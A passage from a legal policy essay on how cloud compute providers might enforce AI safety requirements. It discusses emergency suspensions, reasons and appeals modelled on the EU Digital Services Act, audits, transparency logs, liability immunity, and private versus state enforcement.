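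Providers should be able to act before a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize rotten poultry before a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. A provider could similarly suspend a model that was attacking hospitals, but would have to restore service after perhaps 72 hours unless the regulator confirmed the suspension. The statute should define an emergency narrowly, because claims of urgency can be doubtful. The Pentagon claimed urgency with Anthropic, yet the day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

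An order requirement would not stop every private refusal on safety grounds. A provider could give a commercial reason instead, or wait for the contract to expire. Forcing it to keep a customer indefinitely would amount to a duty to serve.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the best existing model for giving customers reasons and appeals. When a hosting company, including a cloud company, restricts a customer because its content is illegal or breaks the company's terms, it must explain the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms such as Facebook must also offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after the decision, and their users can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding.

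These rights would need changes to work for compute. A missing safety certificate is not illegal content, so the duty to give reasons might not apply, and the appeal rights do not cover ordinary cloud services. The dispute bodies also normally have 90 days to decide, which is long enough for a whole training run. A compute law should require reasons on the day of the suspension and a binding decision within about a week. A frontier developer could probably tolerate a wrongful suspension of that length, though it would be expensive.

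Outside audits would help detect unequal treatment, such as a provider being stricter with rivals than with its own laboratory. The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Those auditors have to sample from millions of decisions, but a compute provider has so few frontier customers that an auditor could read every file. An annual audit would come too late to save a particular training run, so it can only supplement appeals.

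Transparency reports are easy to produce, but they can expose individual customers. If a provider with three frontier customers reports one suspension, people will try to guess which customer it was, and competitors or attackers might exploit the information. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce this risk. A log of government requests, including phone calls and other informal contacts, would be the most useful thing to publish. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* and the payday lenders both struggled to show what officials had caused, and a log would give developers that evidence.

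Providers that obey a valid order should be immune from liability, but extending that immunity to voluntary refusals would do harm. Since 1996 American law has protected online companies that remove material they consider objectionable, as long as they act in good faith. A similar rule for compute would take away the developer's contract claim, often its only remedy when a provider acts without an order. If an order turns out to be wrong, the government should compensate the developer.

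### The alternatives to private enforcement

Defenders of compute enforcement can reply that the alternatives may be worse. If providers had no role, the government could rely on developers' own reports, which would weaken enforcement. It could instead put its own inspectors and off switches in data centres, but it would then learn much more about private computing than it would from a provider that only checked certificates.

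A private company can also resist the government in a way a government inspector cannot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft read the Anthropic designation narrowly and kept serving Anthropic, which protected it for a month before any court had ruled. They had financial reasons, and the broader demand had no legal basis. They would almost certainly have obeyed a lawful order, but the operators of a state-run cluster would have had no reason to hesitate.

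Private power is also less dangerous when it is divided among several companies. A developer that Amazon rejects can try Google or Oracle, so a mistaken refusal by one company may only delay it. A law that makes every provider refuse the same developer removes that option. This would restrain reckless developers more effectively, but it would also do more harm to a developer refused by mistake, so a compulsory scheme needs stronger safeguards than one company's discretion does.

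The reply gives good reason to keep compute enforcement but little reason to leave it unregulated. Requiring an order and a quick appeal would delay enforcement by only a few days in most cases, and the emergency exception would cover the rest. The harder problem is that these safeguards depend on the government following its own rules. A hostile administration could misuse even a well-drafted statute, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a court might need a month to stop it.
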